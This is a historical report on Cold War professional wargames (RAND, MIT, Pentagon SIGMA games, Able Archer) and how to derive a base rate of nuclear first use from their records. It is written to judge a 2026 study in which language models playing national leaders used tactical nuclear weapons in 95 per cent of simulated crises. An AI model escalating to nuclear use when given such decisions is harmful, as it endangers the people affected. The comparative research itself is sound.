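# Nuclear first use and restraint in Cold War professional wargames, and the base rate they give for judging language models

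## What the professional games were and how they were played

A political-military game is a crisis exercise in which teams represent governments, debate what to do, and submit written decisions to umpires. American officials, military officers and academic strategists played many of these games during the Cold War. Either side could have used nuclear weapons in a good number of them, and the US government has since declassified many of the records.

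In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, play opposing leaders in 21 simulated crises, and found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. Judging whether that rate is unusual requires knowing how often people used nuclear weapons in their own games, so the records of the professional games are now relevant.

For counting purposes, the nuclear threshold is the line between fighting without nuclear weapons and any explosive use of one. First use is the first decision in a game, by either side, to detonate a nuclear weapon against the other. Putting bombers on alert, making a threat or launching a retaliatory strike does not count as first use. Tactical use means strikes on forces on or near the battlefield, and strategic use means strikes on the adversary's homeland, long-range forces or cities.

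A base rate is the share of comparable cases in which an event occurred, and it serves as the starting expectation for a new case. The comparable cases are called the reference class. If k of the n games in the class include a nuclear first use, the base rate is k/n. An analyst who includes the wrong games can therefore get a misleading rate even if they read every file correctly.

### From RAND to the Pentagon

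Governments ran political games before the Cold War. In *Political Gaming* (1959), Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reports that the German military academy began holding yearly games for officers, politicians and businessmen in the early 1930s, and that Japanese planners gamed the attack on the United States in the summer of 1941.

The American games began in 1954 and 1955 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the Air Force. RAND's mathematicians and social scientists, who worked in separate divisions, disagreed about what a game of international politics should be, and each group built its own. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of these games, describes the dispute as over whether international politics was a science open to quantitative prediction or closer to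 an art. The two games also had opposite outcomes on nuclear use.

The social scientists' format was the one that spread. According to Bloomfield, RAND's experimenters soon stopped assigning numerical values to political and economic factors, because they thought a formal scoring system would oversimplify the world, and relied on human judgement instead. Each playing team wrote down its move, and a team of umpires ruled on whether the move was plausible before it took effect. A second non-playing team, called "nature", made trouble elsewhere in the world when play got slow.

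Bloomfield took the idea to MIT, where he and the economist Thomas Schelling, known for his work on bargaining and deterrence, developed it further. MIT ran twelve senior-level games between 1958 and 1971. The first, in the autumn of 1958, had ten teams and began with a coup against the Communist regime in Poland. The players behaved as if they were at a diplomatic conference, with foreign ministers going in and out of one another's offices. Poland was a very dangerous place for a crisis, but Bloomfield concluded from the game that a crisis like this need not end in fighting if the teams faithfully imitate their governments.

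Schelling and Bloomfield inherited a format in which each player took a character role, such as foreign minister or head of government. They had each team decide as a committee instead. They also focused the moves more on military decisions and left out much of the diplomacy that had filled the first game.

Both changes were only partial. In the second MIT game, in 1960, the organisers named only a chairman, a military adviser and a rapporteur on each team of seven, but a "President" with a style of his own still emerged on the American side. The written moves in that game included communiqués and diplomatic messages as well as military orders. The organisers had cut the minor moves so that the fundamental choices, above all whether to commit forces, stood out on paper. That makes those choices easier to count in the files, but a team that escalated in one of these games usually had options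 other than force.

The Pentagon adopted the format in 1961, the year Schelling ran games on the Berlin crisis for the Kennedy administration. The Joint War Games Agency, which served the Joint Chiefs of Staff, became the main organiser of official games. Its successor, the Studies, Analysis and Gaming Agency (SAGA), continued the work, and the National Defense University in Washington later ran games as well.

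The Pentagon's teams were larger than MIT's. SIGMA I-64, a game about escalation in Vietnam that the agency held from 6 to 9 April 1964, had three teams of about fifteen people each, drawn from civilian government, the military and the intelligence agencies, according to the Hoover Institution's catalogue of wargames. The catalogue entry gives the number of moves as two in its summary but as three or more in its subject tags, which suggests that the surviving documentation is not always consistent.

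### One game, move by move

The best procedural account of a single game is Bloomfield's *The Political Exercise* (1961), which describes the timetable, rules and many of the failings of POLEX II, the second MIT exercise. The game was held at a country house outside Boston from 14 to 17 September 1960.

Preparation took little time. Bloomfield, the game director, spent about three weeks on it. A graduate student who knew the region spent five weeks on a background paper, fact sheets on treaties, a list of the local army's forces and a ten-page scenario describing the world in September 1961, one year ahead. The players received these papers a week before the game, but the organisers withheld the crisis itself so that it would come with some of the shock of a real one.

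The players received the scenario on Wednesday morning. Rebels in an underdeveloped country had risen against a pro-Western government, and the fighting was splitting the country into zones. The Soviet Union had backed the rebels at once, and the government was publicly appealing to Washington for help. The Blue team, which by convention plays the United States and its allies, and the Red team, which plays the adversary, then went to separate rooms. A third group, Control, judges outcomes and updates the scenario. In this game it had two umpires and five consultants, including specialists on the region and a military adviser.

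Red's instructions were to do what the Soviet leadership of the day would probably do. Blue could look for the best strategy, and did not have to imitate the sitting administration or either candidate in that autumn's presidential election. Blue's choices in this game are therefore evidence of what experienced Americans thought wise in the circumstances, not a forecast of what President Eisenhower would have done.

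Each team began by writing an estimate of the situation, its objectives, and the contingencies it foresaw. It then debated and decided on a first move, due at three in the afternoon. A move is one round of deliberation and decision by a team, after which Control advances the game clock. Moves were typed, Red's on red paper and Blue's on blue, and went to the umpires because the two teams had no direct contact.

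Control spent the rest of the afternoon and part of the evening on its reply. It checked that the moves were plausible, worked out how they affected each other, decided how every other country would react, and added intelligence reports of the sort each side might have received. It described the new situation on white paper, and both teams started the next move from there. Control could step in before the end of a period if something drastic happened. If a team decided outright to commit military forces, Control introduced that decision into the game immediately. It waited until the end of the period to introduce plans that only deployed forces and made their use depend on later events. This report counts a contingency plan that mentions nuclear strikes as first use only if a team decides to carry it out.

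The second and third moves took up Thursday. By that evening, both teams were still avoiding a military confrontation, but the umpires wanted to study the use or withholding of force in a mounting crisis. Overnight they moved the game clock forward thirty days. On Friday morning they told each team that its position had badly eroded and would keep eroding unless it at least considered sending in its own troops. The teams then made their fourth move, and play ended with hostilities under way.

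One umpire defended the jump by saying that Control had accelerated the crisis and had not invented it. That may be true, but these two teams had avoided the fight for three moves when left to themselves. The jump shows how much a game's result can depend on Control, and that organisers were inclined to push towards conflict. A rate of escalation taken from games like this one therefore partly reflects deliberate pressure.

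POLEX II was still free play, in which players may choose or refuse to use nuclear weapons and nobody has fixed the outcome beforehand. The umpires had no ending in mind, and one participant admitted being somewhat disappointed to learn this. In a scripted exercise, by contrast, staffs rehearse procedures and the planners have written the nuclear release into the scenario.

The organisers had also found a way to keep a game going after shooting started. Each team and Control had a military adviser, and if fighting broke out the three advisers would meet and quickly estimate where the armies would stand after one day, three days, and so on. The teams could then return to political decisions with the battle still in progress. Earlier political games had tended to stop when war began, and a game that stops there can provide little evidence of whether its players would have used nuclear weapons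 later.

On Saturday morning everyone met for a three-and-a-half-hour critique, where the teams explained their strategies and learned what the other side had been thinking. Bloomfield had written after the first game that nearly everyone considered the critique the most valuable part. It is also useful to later readers because players give their reasons there. The after-action report is the organisers' official account of a game.

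Most professional games followed this pattern with small variations, running for three to six moves over three or four days. The players' schedules limited the length. After the first game, Bloomfield thought five days ideal, but participants in the second told him that people of the calibre he wanted would not come for that long.

### The players and their involvement

The records are worth taking seriously mainly because the players were so senior. Players in the SIGMA games on Southeast Asia, held in the Pentagon basement between 1962 and 1967, included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force (War on the Rocks, *When the World's at Stake*). The political scientist Reid Pauly calls players with experience in diplomatic or military strategy "strategic elites." In *Would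 U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), he uses the declassified records to explain why such players held back from nuclear attack.

The MIT games drew a more academic group. Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, traced all 148 senior participants in the nine games that MIT held from 1958 to 1964. Ninety-five worked in research or teaching and 53 in policy or staff jobs. Fifty-seven came from universities (including nine students), 38 from the Defense Department and the armed services, 18 from the State Department and four from the CIA. Of the 148 participants, 122 played in only one of the nine games.

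Eighty-two of the 148 answered the survey, and 77 of them rated their own involvement. Fifty (64.9 per cent of the 77) called it extreme or intense, 23 moderate or fair, and four low. The researchers interviewed 25 people in person, and 19 of them had good or fair recall of the specifics of their last game, in some cases after six years.

MIT was surveying players about its own game, and those who had enjoyed it may have been more likely to reply, a bias that Barringer and Whaley also worried about. Still, only a very large bias could have produced that result from a bored group of players. The respondents were also willing to complain. When asked what had felt unreal, 38 of 74 named Control's handling of the game, including its treatment of time.

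Players in a game know that no real people will die on their orders, and they don't face the other business a government has to handle during a crisis. Americans playing Red also do not necessarily choose as Soviet leaders would have, and Bloomfield conceded this defect from the start.

The survey gives some hint of how the lack of real consequences affected players. Of 77 respondents, 25 said they had been more willing to take risks in the game than they would normally have expected, nine said less willing, and 43 noticed no difference. The answers about aggression were similar, with 25 of 79 reporting more and ten reporting less. If these recollections are right, the games made few players more cautious, so the artificial setting alone would be hard-pressed to explain the restraint in the record. But the players were judging themselves, and the researchers asked about risk in general, not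 about nuclear weapons.

Barringer and Whaley also gave their respondents a set of crises from the first eight games and asked what would probably happen in reality. One was an armed revolt in Iran against the Shah, in which American and Soviet forces had both intervened directly during the game. None of the eight respondents who had taken part in that game thought direct intervention by both was likely, compared with 12 of the other 60. Eight people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the case closely resembles POLEX II. If it was the same game, Control had pushed these players into a clash they did not expect to happen in reality.

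## Choosing which games count: free play, scripted exercises and mathematical games

A political-military game should count towards a rate of nuclear first use only if its scenario gave players an occasion to consider using nuclear weapons and they could have refused. Many recorded Cold War games, including some of the best known, fail one of these conditions.

Ignoring either condition distorts the base rate. Suppose that 20 sound games contain two first uses, a rate of 10 per cent. Adding ten exercises in which the planners had already decided on a nuclear strike raises the rate to 12 in 30, or 40 per cent. Adding ten games about disputes too small for anyone to consider nuclear weapons instead lowers it to 2 in 30, or about 7 per cent.

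For a game to count, a team must have been able to refuse to use nuclear weapons without ending the game. Pressure on the teams does not rule a game out, though an analyst should note it. In POLEX II, the umpires pushed both teams towards a fight, but the teams still chose their own next move.

It is harder to judge whether players had an occasion to use nuclear weapons. Counting only games in which someone proposed a nuclear strike would exclude those whose players calmed the crisis early, which are some of the most restrained games in the record. It is safer to judge only by what the scenario and Control presented to the players. They had an occasion if they faced a war, or a serious risk of one, with stakes that would have led a real government to consider nuclear use. The analyst should decide this before looking at how the game ended.

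### RAND's two Cold War Games

The mathematicians and the social scientists at RAND each had a game called the Cold War Game. Alexander Mood, Olaf Helmer and J. O'Connell guided the design of the mathematicians' version, which they hoped to develop into a device for testing real strategies. Helmer wanted political experts to help set up the model but not to make judgements while it ran. He compared the human player to an analogue computer that takes in stimuli from its surroundings and produces strategic decisions.

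Each player ran a "power focus" instead of a single government, and together they managed nineteen countries with simple economies of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage one another, overthrow governments, acquire foreign bases, and fight conventional or atomic wars. They played in the open on pegboards, so everyone could see much of what the others were doing.

The rules also set the effects of a hydrogen bomb attack, in a table that the political scientist John Emery reproduces in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*. If nobody had hit the attacker earlier that year, and nobody had hit the target the year before, the target lost 50 per cent of its capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its military forces. Otherwise the losses were 30, 15 and 15 per cent. In a third level of attack, the target always lost 60, 40 and 30 per cent. A quarter of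 the effective population went into emergency service the following year. If a country suffered several attacks in one year, only the worst one counted.

These numbers gave players a reason to strike first. At the lower levels, a player who attacked an undamaged rival destroyed half its capital, while a victim who hit back in the same year destroyed only 30 per cent of the attacker's. A second bomb of the same strength did no further harm to a country already hit that year. Emery treats the table mainly as evidence of how abstract the game was, but its payoffs also made nuclear war survivable.

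Players in the mathematicians' game used nuclear weapons several times. In one early round, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who controlled a synthetic Middle East, then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years of game time and stopped when atomic war broke out. RAND had recorded the entire two-week game but no longer had a device to play the 1954 recordings, so Emery could not hear what the players said.

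The social scientists thought the design was ridiculous. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer, Joseph Goldsen and Victor Hunt built their own version, and RAND played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds lasted a few days each and were mostly for working out their design. In the summer of 1955, a dozen RAND staff spent about half their time for four weeks on the third round. The fourth round's 13 team members, including three senior foreign service officers from the State Department, spent nearly all their working time on it for a month.

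The players formed American, Soviet and Western European teams and could attempt anything within their government's power. Moves were secret, though the referees could leak part of a move to the other side or pass on misinformation. Only the American team could pursue whatever strategy it judged best, as was later the case in POLEX II. No one used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds.

Emery attributes the difference to realism. He argues that the social scientists' game was lifelike enough to engage the players' emotions, so they felt responsible for their orders and held back, while the mathematicians reduced the dead to percentages and felt no such responsibility. His best evidence comes from W. P. Davison, a RAND researcher who also directed a political game at MIT. Davison wrote in 1958 that participants acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called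 for bold policies in print or in the classroom became as cautious as the governments they had criticised. Goldhamer and Speier likewise reported that players gained new insight into the moral and intellectual difficulties of making foreign policy.

The archive contains no explicit moral argument from either game. Emery thinks ethics still influenced the players through intuition, and he cites the contrast between the games as support. He argues that if self-interest or the fear of retaliation were enough to explain restraint, both groups should have shown it.

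That argument would work if nuclear war had been equally damaging in both games. In the social scientists' game, the consequences of a nuclear exchange would have depended on the referees and the players' imaginations. In the mathematicians' game, players could look up their losses beforehand and carry on with what remained. A self-interested player might well have attacked under one set of rules and held back under the other. The games also differed in who played, how long they lasted, whether moves were secret and whether a referee could block a move. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

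The mathematicians may not have been trying to behave like governments. Helmer replied to his critics that realism, at least in detail, "had been neither aimed for nor claimed", and players who understand a game that way may drop a bomb to see what happens next under the rules. Emery concedes that it is not certain why the mathematicians' players crossed the nuclear threshold, and he lists weak commitment to the game and deliberate testing of its limits among the possible reasons. Immersion does not guarantee restraint either, since MIT's players reported strong involvement and players still used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games in Pauly's sample. Emery's account is a reasonable explanation of why the social scientists' players became cautious, but it is only one of several possible explanations of why the two games ended differently.

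The base rate must exclude the mathematicians' game. It was not a political-military game, because it had no teams deciding as governments, although its players were free to refuse and had many chances to do so. The surviving accounts also give no firm number of rounds, so "several times" cannot be converted into a rate.

The social scientists' game is harder to classify. Its players were clearly free to refuse to use nuclear weapons, but play began from the world as it stood, or from a point not far in the future, and the rules did not require a crisis. In one sequence the Soviet team modernised its forces, pursued a "peaceful" foreign policy and avoided anything sensationally aggressive. The Western teams then argued at length about defence budgets, the huge casualties an atomic war in Europe would cause, and whether America should share nuclear weapons with its allies, but they did not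 face a decision about firing one. Counting all four rounds as non-use would add four games to the total for restraint, two of them design trials, with little evidence that the players were ever under much pressure to use nuclear weapons.

### Exercises that rehearsed nuclear release

Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise now famous for the alarm it may have caused in Moscow, ended with two rounds of simulated nuclear strikes. A count based only on outcomes would record it as a first use by Blue. Documents published in *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) give good grounds for leaving it out. They are a summary from the files of SHAPE, the headquarters of NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and US Air Force reports on the exercise.

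Headquarters staffs began work on 7 November 1983, three days into the war described in the written scenario. In that scenario, Orange, which represented the Warsaw Pact, had attacked on 4 November and had used chemical weapons across the whole theatre by the end of 6 November. According to the SHAPE summary, the planners wanted the situation to deteriorate this way because the exercise was meant to test the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear operations.

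The officer playing the supreme commander asked for political guidance on nuclear weapons early on the first day. On the morning of 8 November he requested limited strikes on preselected fixed targets. He received approval that evening, and the simulated strikes followed the next morning. Orange did not stop, so he requested more strikes late on 9 November, received approval by the following afternoon, and struck again on the morning of 11 November. The exercise then ended on its long-planned schedule.

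Small response cells in Washington and London stood in for the political authorities, and the exercise's directing staff simulated NATO's. SHAPE's chief historian told Jones that no national leaders took part and that nobody had ever planned for them to. Someone in one of those cells could presumably have sent a refusal, but headquarters from Norway southwards would then have been unable to practise the procedure they had assembled for. According to the Air Force's after-action report, the supreme commander had also decided before the start to reduce the level of nuclear exchange. Since organisers could reduce the amount of nuclear use in advance, that amount is not a finding about the players. An Air Force history accurately describes the event as having "remained primarily a nuclear procedures exercise", so the exercise does not belong in the base rate.

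Wintex-Cimex 83, a large NATO exercise held in March 1983, also ended with the approval of nuclear release requests. According to a slide from its review, the exercise would have benefited from more political input from Washington. Proud Prophet, which American officials played the same year, is harder to classify.

Exercises of this sort would far outnumber the political games in any sample. Blackwell (2020) counted 208 land-based nuclear exercises between 1951 and 1990, of which the United States held 113 and the Soviet Union 95. The count appears in *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the US government.

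Blackwell finds that the United States held nine nuclear exercises from 1961 to 1970, when the Vietnam War was disrupting its programme. In the same period, US intelligence reported on nine other exercises, in which it had watched the Warsaw Pact cross the nuclear threshold. In all nine of these, the Pact's forces crossed at the same point in exercise time as NATO's, most often within the first two days of hostilities. Blackwell gives no such timing for the American exercises.

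The Warsaw Pact's rate of nine in nine provides very little information on whether commanders would choose nuclear war, about as much as a single exercise would, because Soviet planners were repeating one plot. NATO would attack with conventional forces and prepare a nuclear strike, Soviet intelligence would detect the preparations, and the Pact would fire before NATO could. Blackwell calls this the unvarying concept of Soviet nuclear exercises until the 1980s.

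American intelligence analysts argued about this inference at the time. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency expected a pre-emptive nuclear strike because they thought Soviet forces would fight as they trained. CIA analysts looked at logistics, mobilisation and politics, and concluded that the Soviet Union could not carry out the plan and would have good reason not to try. John Hines, a military intelligence analyst who later interviewed many former Soviet commanders, came to believe that too many of his colleagues had overstated the Soviet inclination to strike first, though he accepted that pre-emption had been official operational doctrine from the late 1960s into the early 1980s. An exercise is good evidence of planning for nuclear use, but not of willingness to order it.

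A scripted exercise can still be frightening. Adrian Danilevich, a former Soviet general, recalled one in 1972 that was to end with the live launch of three missiles carrying dummy warheads. When Leonid Brezhnev had to push the button, he turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked his defence minister several times whether this was really an exercise. But his own staff had arranged the test and the warheads were dummies, so we cannot infer from his reaction what he would have decided in a war.

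The labels in the files do not help much in sorting exercises from games. Blackwell describes NATO as preferring "free-play" field exercises, but there the term means that two forces manoeuvred against each other without a fixed result, not that anyone could keep the war conventional. SNOWFALL, a 1952 manoeuvre in New York State with 33,561 troops, was two-sided, yet its organisers reserved atomic weapons for the final phase, in which the aggressor fired first and the friendly force replied. The commanders had some freedom in how they fought the battle, but apparently could not decide whether it would go nuclear.

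DESERT STRIKE, held in the American Southwest in 1964, comes closest to an exception. Nearly 90,000 troops took part, and retired generals and former senior political officials sat as a simulated War Cabinet that directed when and how the forces could use nuclear weapons. Both sides carried out tactical and theatre strikes. If the cabinet could withhold permission, DESERT STRIKE would be close to a political-military game. But the phrase "when and how" suggests that the use of nuclear weapons had already been decided, and practising large-scale tactical nuclear warfare was a main part of the event. It should stay out of the count unless records emerge of the cabinet debating whether to refuse permission.

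### Games that tested the weapons

Some analysts used wargames to measure what nuclear weapons could do. Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967), scientists working for JASON, a division of the IDA, reviewed four of these games in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, which examined whether tactical nuclear weapons would help the United States in Vietnam. They concluded that the weapons would bring no decisive advantage if only the United States used them, and that the military effects would be strongly adverse if the enemy could reply in kind.

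Two of the games came from Project OREGON TRAIL, a study of tactical nuclear war that reported in 1965. The Research Analysis Corporation played them primarily to compare possible future force structures. In both games, only the United States used nuclear weapons, and the average strike caused about 100 enemy casualties. In a later phase of one game, American forces hunted dispersed troops in the hills and destroyed an infantry battalion. They stopped after 29 hours of game time with little resolved.

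RAND's two games were larger and less detailed. In Vietnam-3 (1957), Red invaded South Vietnam and lost 33,000 troops to 34 nuclear weapons in 26 days. In Seasia-1 (1961), a Red force of 310,000 entered Laos and Thailand and lost 140,000 troops to 208 weapons in 30 days. These losses average roughly 970 and 670 dead per weapon, far above the OREGON TRAIL average. Dyson and colleagues thought the RAND estimates were probably too high by a factor of ten, mainly because RAND's players had not let Red react intelligently, for instance by moving in small groups under forest cover over several months.

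They also found that all the games left out the possibility of enemy nuclear use and covered only days or weeks of fighting, when a real war in the region would last years. The bigger problem for counting first use is that Blue was always going to fire, because the analysts would have had nothing to measure otherwise. Counting these four games would add four first uses in four attempts, all of them results of the research design.

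OREGON TRAIL also gives some evidence of what happened when people had to take the politics seriously. Its organisers ran one politico-military game, which fell short of its purpose, and abandoned a second before they had finished constructing it. The project's report blamed this largely on the gamers, who did not believe that either superpower would use tactical nuclear weapons for anything less than national survival, or that a government would let its survival depend on the outcome of an arbitrarily limited battle.

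Dyson and colleagues took this as a sign that the experts knew the limits of their discipline and were rightly reluctant to predict long-range politics. It could equally be the kind of restraint a base rate is supposed to capture. If so, the record is incomplete, because when organisers cancel a game after players reject its premise, it isn't counted as a case of non-use. How often this happened is unknown. Such cancellations would make the surviving games overstate how willing potential players were to use nuclear weapons.

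### Scenarios that start after the decision

War plans, procurement cases and deterrence studies all contain scenarios of how a nuclear war might go, and they are far easier to find than game files. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why these scenarios so often include nuclear use when no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite dozens of wars and crises involving nuclear powers. He answers that the scenarios exist to work out what to do once leaders have decided to use nuclear weapons, and that the decision itself is "assumed rather than contested".

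His main example is the Soviet first strike, which American officials and strategists debated for much of the Cold War. In this scenario, the Soviet Union destroys American missiles in their silos, bombers on the ground and submarines in port, then threatens American cities unless Washington accepts a ceasefire. Melvin Laird, defence secretary under President Nixon, used it to argue for a missile defence system, and others used it to argue for the MX, a new missile. Critics raised technical objections. One was that land-based missiles carried less than a fifth of the American weapons able to reach the Soviet Union, so thousands would survive to retaliate.

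Few people on either side asked what Moscow would want from such an attack. The physicist Edward Teller did suggest some aims, including confining American influence to English-speaking North America. In 1983 a group of Harvard experts described an attack that killed 15 million Americans and attributed it to a deep crisis over Berlin, but did not explain how the crisis led to the attack.

Michaels proposes that a credible scenario should meet four political requirements:

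- It should explain why nuclear weapons serve the leaders' political aims better than the alternatives.
- It should describe the presumably extreme circumstances that overturn a long-standing policy of non-use.
- It should identify who takes the decision, and when.
- It should recognise that these leaders know how far nuclear use would change international politics.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and consultant in the social scientists' 1956 game, answered this kind of criticism with an example. He once asked colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and the result was unbelievable, even though the war had happened. Michaels replies that policy analysis must be based on how states have behaved, and that anyone who departs from that record should explain why.

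Michaels is persuasive about planning documents, but an analyst who used his requirements to screen games would get too low a base rate. If a team fired a nuclear weapon for a poor reason, in circumstances no worse than those of past crises, the game would fail the requirements and the analyst would discard it as unlike history. Only the requirement about who decides, and when, is safe to apply to games, because it helps a reader find the decision in a file without prejudging what it was.

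Planning scenarios don't count because they have an author but no players, so nobody could refuse to use nuclear weapons. Michaels, citing a 1973 paper by Harvey DeWeerd, who had played on the Western European team in RAND's 1956 game, warns that when nuclear use did occur in wargames, it was often because designers had stretched the scenario's realism to satisfy their clients. A game like that can still qualify if its players were free to refuse, but the analyst should record who commissioned it and what they wanted to see.

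The borderline records in the table below are best left out of the main calculation and added afterwards to see how much they change the rate.

| Record | Could the players refuse nuclear use? | Did the scenario give them an occasion? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political-military games at MIT and the Pentagon | Yes, in free play | Varies, so check each file | Admit those with an occasion |
| RAND social scientists' game, 1955–56 (four rounds, no use) | Yes | Doubtful, since the rules required no crisis | Borderline |
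| RAND mathematicians' game | Yes | Yes | Exclude: no teams deciding as governments, fixed losses, unknown number of rounds |
| Able Archer 83 | Not in practice | Yes | Exclude: staffs were rehearsing release |
| Warsaw Pact exercises, 1961–70 (nine reported) | No | Yes | Exclude: one plot, repeated |
| SNOWFALL, 1952 | Apparently not | Yes | Exclude: organisers reserved atomic weapons for the final phase |
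| DESERT STRIKE, 1964 | Unclear, though it had a simulated War Cabinet | Yes | Borderline; exclude without evidence that the cabinet could refuse |
| OREGON TRAIL battle games, Vietnam-3 and Seasia-1 | No | Yes | Exclude: nuclear fire was the thing under test |
| OREGON TRAIL politico-military game | Probably | Yes | Borderline: outcome unclear, and the players disbelieved the premise |
| Planning scenarios | No players | Not applicable | Exclude: the author assumes the decision |

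## Reading the files: the Berlin and Vietnam games of the 1960s

To code whether a game included first use, an analyst must know what each team ordered and what Control did with the order. A well-preserved file should record both.

SIGMA I-64, the Pentagon's Vietnam game of April 1964, left a file of this kind. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 final report* is 201 pages long. According to the entry *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* in the Hoover Institution's online wargaming catalogue, it contains the procedures, a summary of play, the opening scenario, the teams' messages and the critique. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Game Outline* describes a companion document with the format, definitions and a fact book of background information for the players. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) contains planning papers, McGeorge Bundy's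 invitation and his acceptance.

The scenario shows whether players had an occasion to use nuclear weapons. Their decisions are in the messages, and Control's updates show which decisions took effect. The summary is quicker to read, but its writers chose what to leave out, so an analyst should use it only to find the relevant message, then code from that. If a player argues in the critique that Blue should have used nuclear weapons, the game still counts as non-use, because the player is giving an opinion after play has ended.

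Some files include comments by people who did not play. The players in SIGMA II-65, held in July 1965, ranged from lieutenant colonels to major generals, with civilians of similar standing. According to the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*, the file also has the script of a video summary and a transcript of the discussion that senior officials held after reviewing it. A recommendation by one of those officials to launch a nuclear strike would not have been a move in the game.

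### Where the files are

Most of the SIGMA papers are in the Lyndon B. Johnson Presidential Library in Texas. The library's *Series Description and Folder Title List* (2023) lists the Joint Chiefs' war games in boxes 30 to 33 of the National Security Files' agency series. Six general volumes cover 1964 to 1968, with SIGMA I-64 in the first and SIGMA II-64 in the second. The third and fourth cover overlapping dates, so papers from a game in July 1965 could be in either. Box 33 has separate folders for the final report, game documentation and fact book from SIGMA I-66.

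The library lists military exercises separately, under the Department of Defense, in boxes 22 to 25, which helps an analyst separate scripted exercises from political-military games. But the headings are organized by agency and title, so the analyst still has to check whether the players could refuse to use nuclear weapons.

Records of games from the Kennedy years have to be found elsewhere, because the Johnson series starts in 1963. The CIA, for example, has released a copy of the invitation to the 1961 Berlin game. Records of the last SIGMA games are also hard to get. An undated draft list, *National Security File Unarranged Files*, includes folders of SIGMA-67 messages from November 1967 and a final report from December, but the library had not decided where to put these folders and was not taking requests to process them.

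Catalogue descriptions can also mislead. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-62 Final Report* has the title of a 1962 game about Laos, but the catalogue describes a RAND game on Berlin from September 1961 and lists both teams' third and fourth moves. Either the description or the title is wrong. The item is worth opening for anyone looking for the end of the Berlin game, but its contents need checking before they are entered under SIGMA I-62.

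Hoover's subject tags also need care, because coding the games from them would introduce errors that are hard to notice. Hoover tags the Berlin game and several of the SIGMA games "nuclear", but the tag doesn't show whether anyone fired a nuclear weapon. The tags are also unreliable on the number of moves, as the conflicting entry for SIGMA I-64 showed.

The surviving files are also a partial sample. According to the introduction to the SIGMA II-65 report, there were three or four senior or cabinet-level games a year, which would mean about 18 to 24 between 1962 and 1967. The Johnson Library's folder titles name only a few series from those years, although the general volumes may contain others.

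### What reviewers withhold

When archivists remove a document from a folder, they list it on a withdrawal sheet. Hoover has a set of these sheets for box 30, which covers the 1964 games. The Johnson Library puts a sheet in the first folder of a group, and it may not apply to every folder that follows. A sheet at the front of box 30 therefore does not prove that archivists removed any pages from the SIGMA I-64 files.

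Secrecy rules make weapon capabilities more likely to be withheld than the players' decisions. The executive order on classified information opens most secret papers after 25 years, but agencies may withhold details that would help someone build or use weapons of mass destruction, would weaken a current weapon system, or would reveal war plans still in effect. The Atomic Energy Act separately protects nuclear weapon data, which can include yields and stockpile numbers. A game's fact book might contain some of this information, but a record of officials deciding in 1964 to bomb an imaginary airfield usually would not, unless it also revealed a real plan or a weapon's performance.

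The Johnson Library's folders from 1967 partly fit this explanation. One folder in box 32 appears, from its position, to be the final report of the games BETA I and II. Its subjects include missiles and nuclear weapons, and the library has marked it "sanitized", meaning released with deletions. By contrast, the library provides online 286 pages of *JCS -- SIGMA I-‘66, Game Documentation, 9/66* (1966), whose subjects are the Vietnam War and peace negotiations, and 256 pages of its companion, *JCS -- SIGMA I‑66, Fact Book, 9/66* (1966).

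The teams' decisions can also be missing from the files. The LBJ Presidential Library's *JCS -- TAU I‑67, Game Documentation, 1/67* (1967) consists of a single page under a national security restriction. The documentation of a whole game cannot fit on one page, so the library has apparently withheld the teams' moves along with everything else. If reviewers withhold more from games in which nuclear weapons mattered most, the open files will bias the base rate by making players look more restrained than they were.

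Partial deletions are easier to work around. If a censor has blacked out the weapon in Blue's order, Control's next update may still describe the explosion, and Red may complain about it in its reply. An analyst should check both before recording non-use, and should code the case as unknown if the file contains no other trace of the result.

### Berlin, September 1961

West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, with small American, British and French garrisons. East Germany closed the border around it on 13 August 1961. Nine days later Paul Nitze, the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs, invited officials to a game about what might happen next. His office sponsored the game, and RAND prepared it under contract.

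In *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, Nitze (1961) asked for secrecy because a misunderstanding inside or outside the government could do serious damage at such a moment. The game would go by the name "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning", so a researcher who searches only for "Berlin" or "game" could easily miss papers with that title.

The memorandum lists proposed participants. Those under the White House heading are Bundy, Walt Rostow, Carl Kaysen, Henry Kissinger and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. The list includes 19 people from the White House, the State Department and Nitze's own office, several as alternates, but Red and Blue were to have only four members each, so many of the 19 cannot have played on either team. Schelling appears in a group of observers and administrators. No names are legible under the CIA heading, and the exemption code beside it refers to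 the protection of intelligence sources and methods. The list is good evidence of the level of player Nitze wanted, but it doesn't show who took part.

The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) confirms that the game ran from 8 to 11 September, with four moves and about four players on each team. The file also includes a memorandum on a second Berlin game, played at Camp David from 29 September to 1 October.

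A paper attached to Nitze's invitation explains the design and credits the basic scheme to Bloomfield, Schelling and their colleague Max Millikan, who had applied it the year before to an imaginary crisis in the Middle East. That earlier game was almost certainly POLEX II, and its Middle East setting makes it more likely to be the Iran game in the later MIT survey. RAND had since modified the scheme and tried it out on Berlin.

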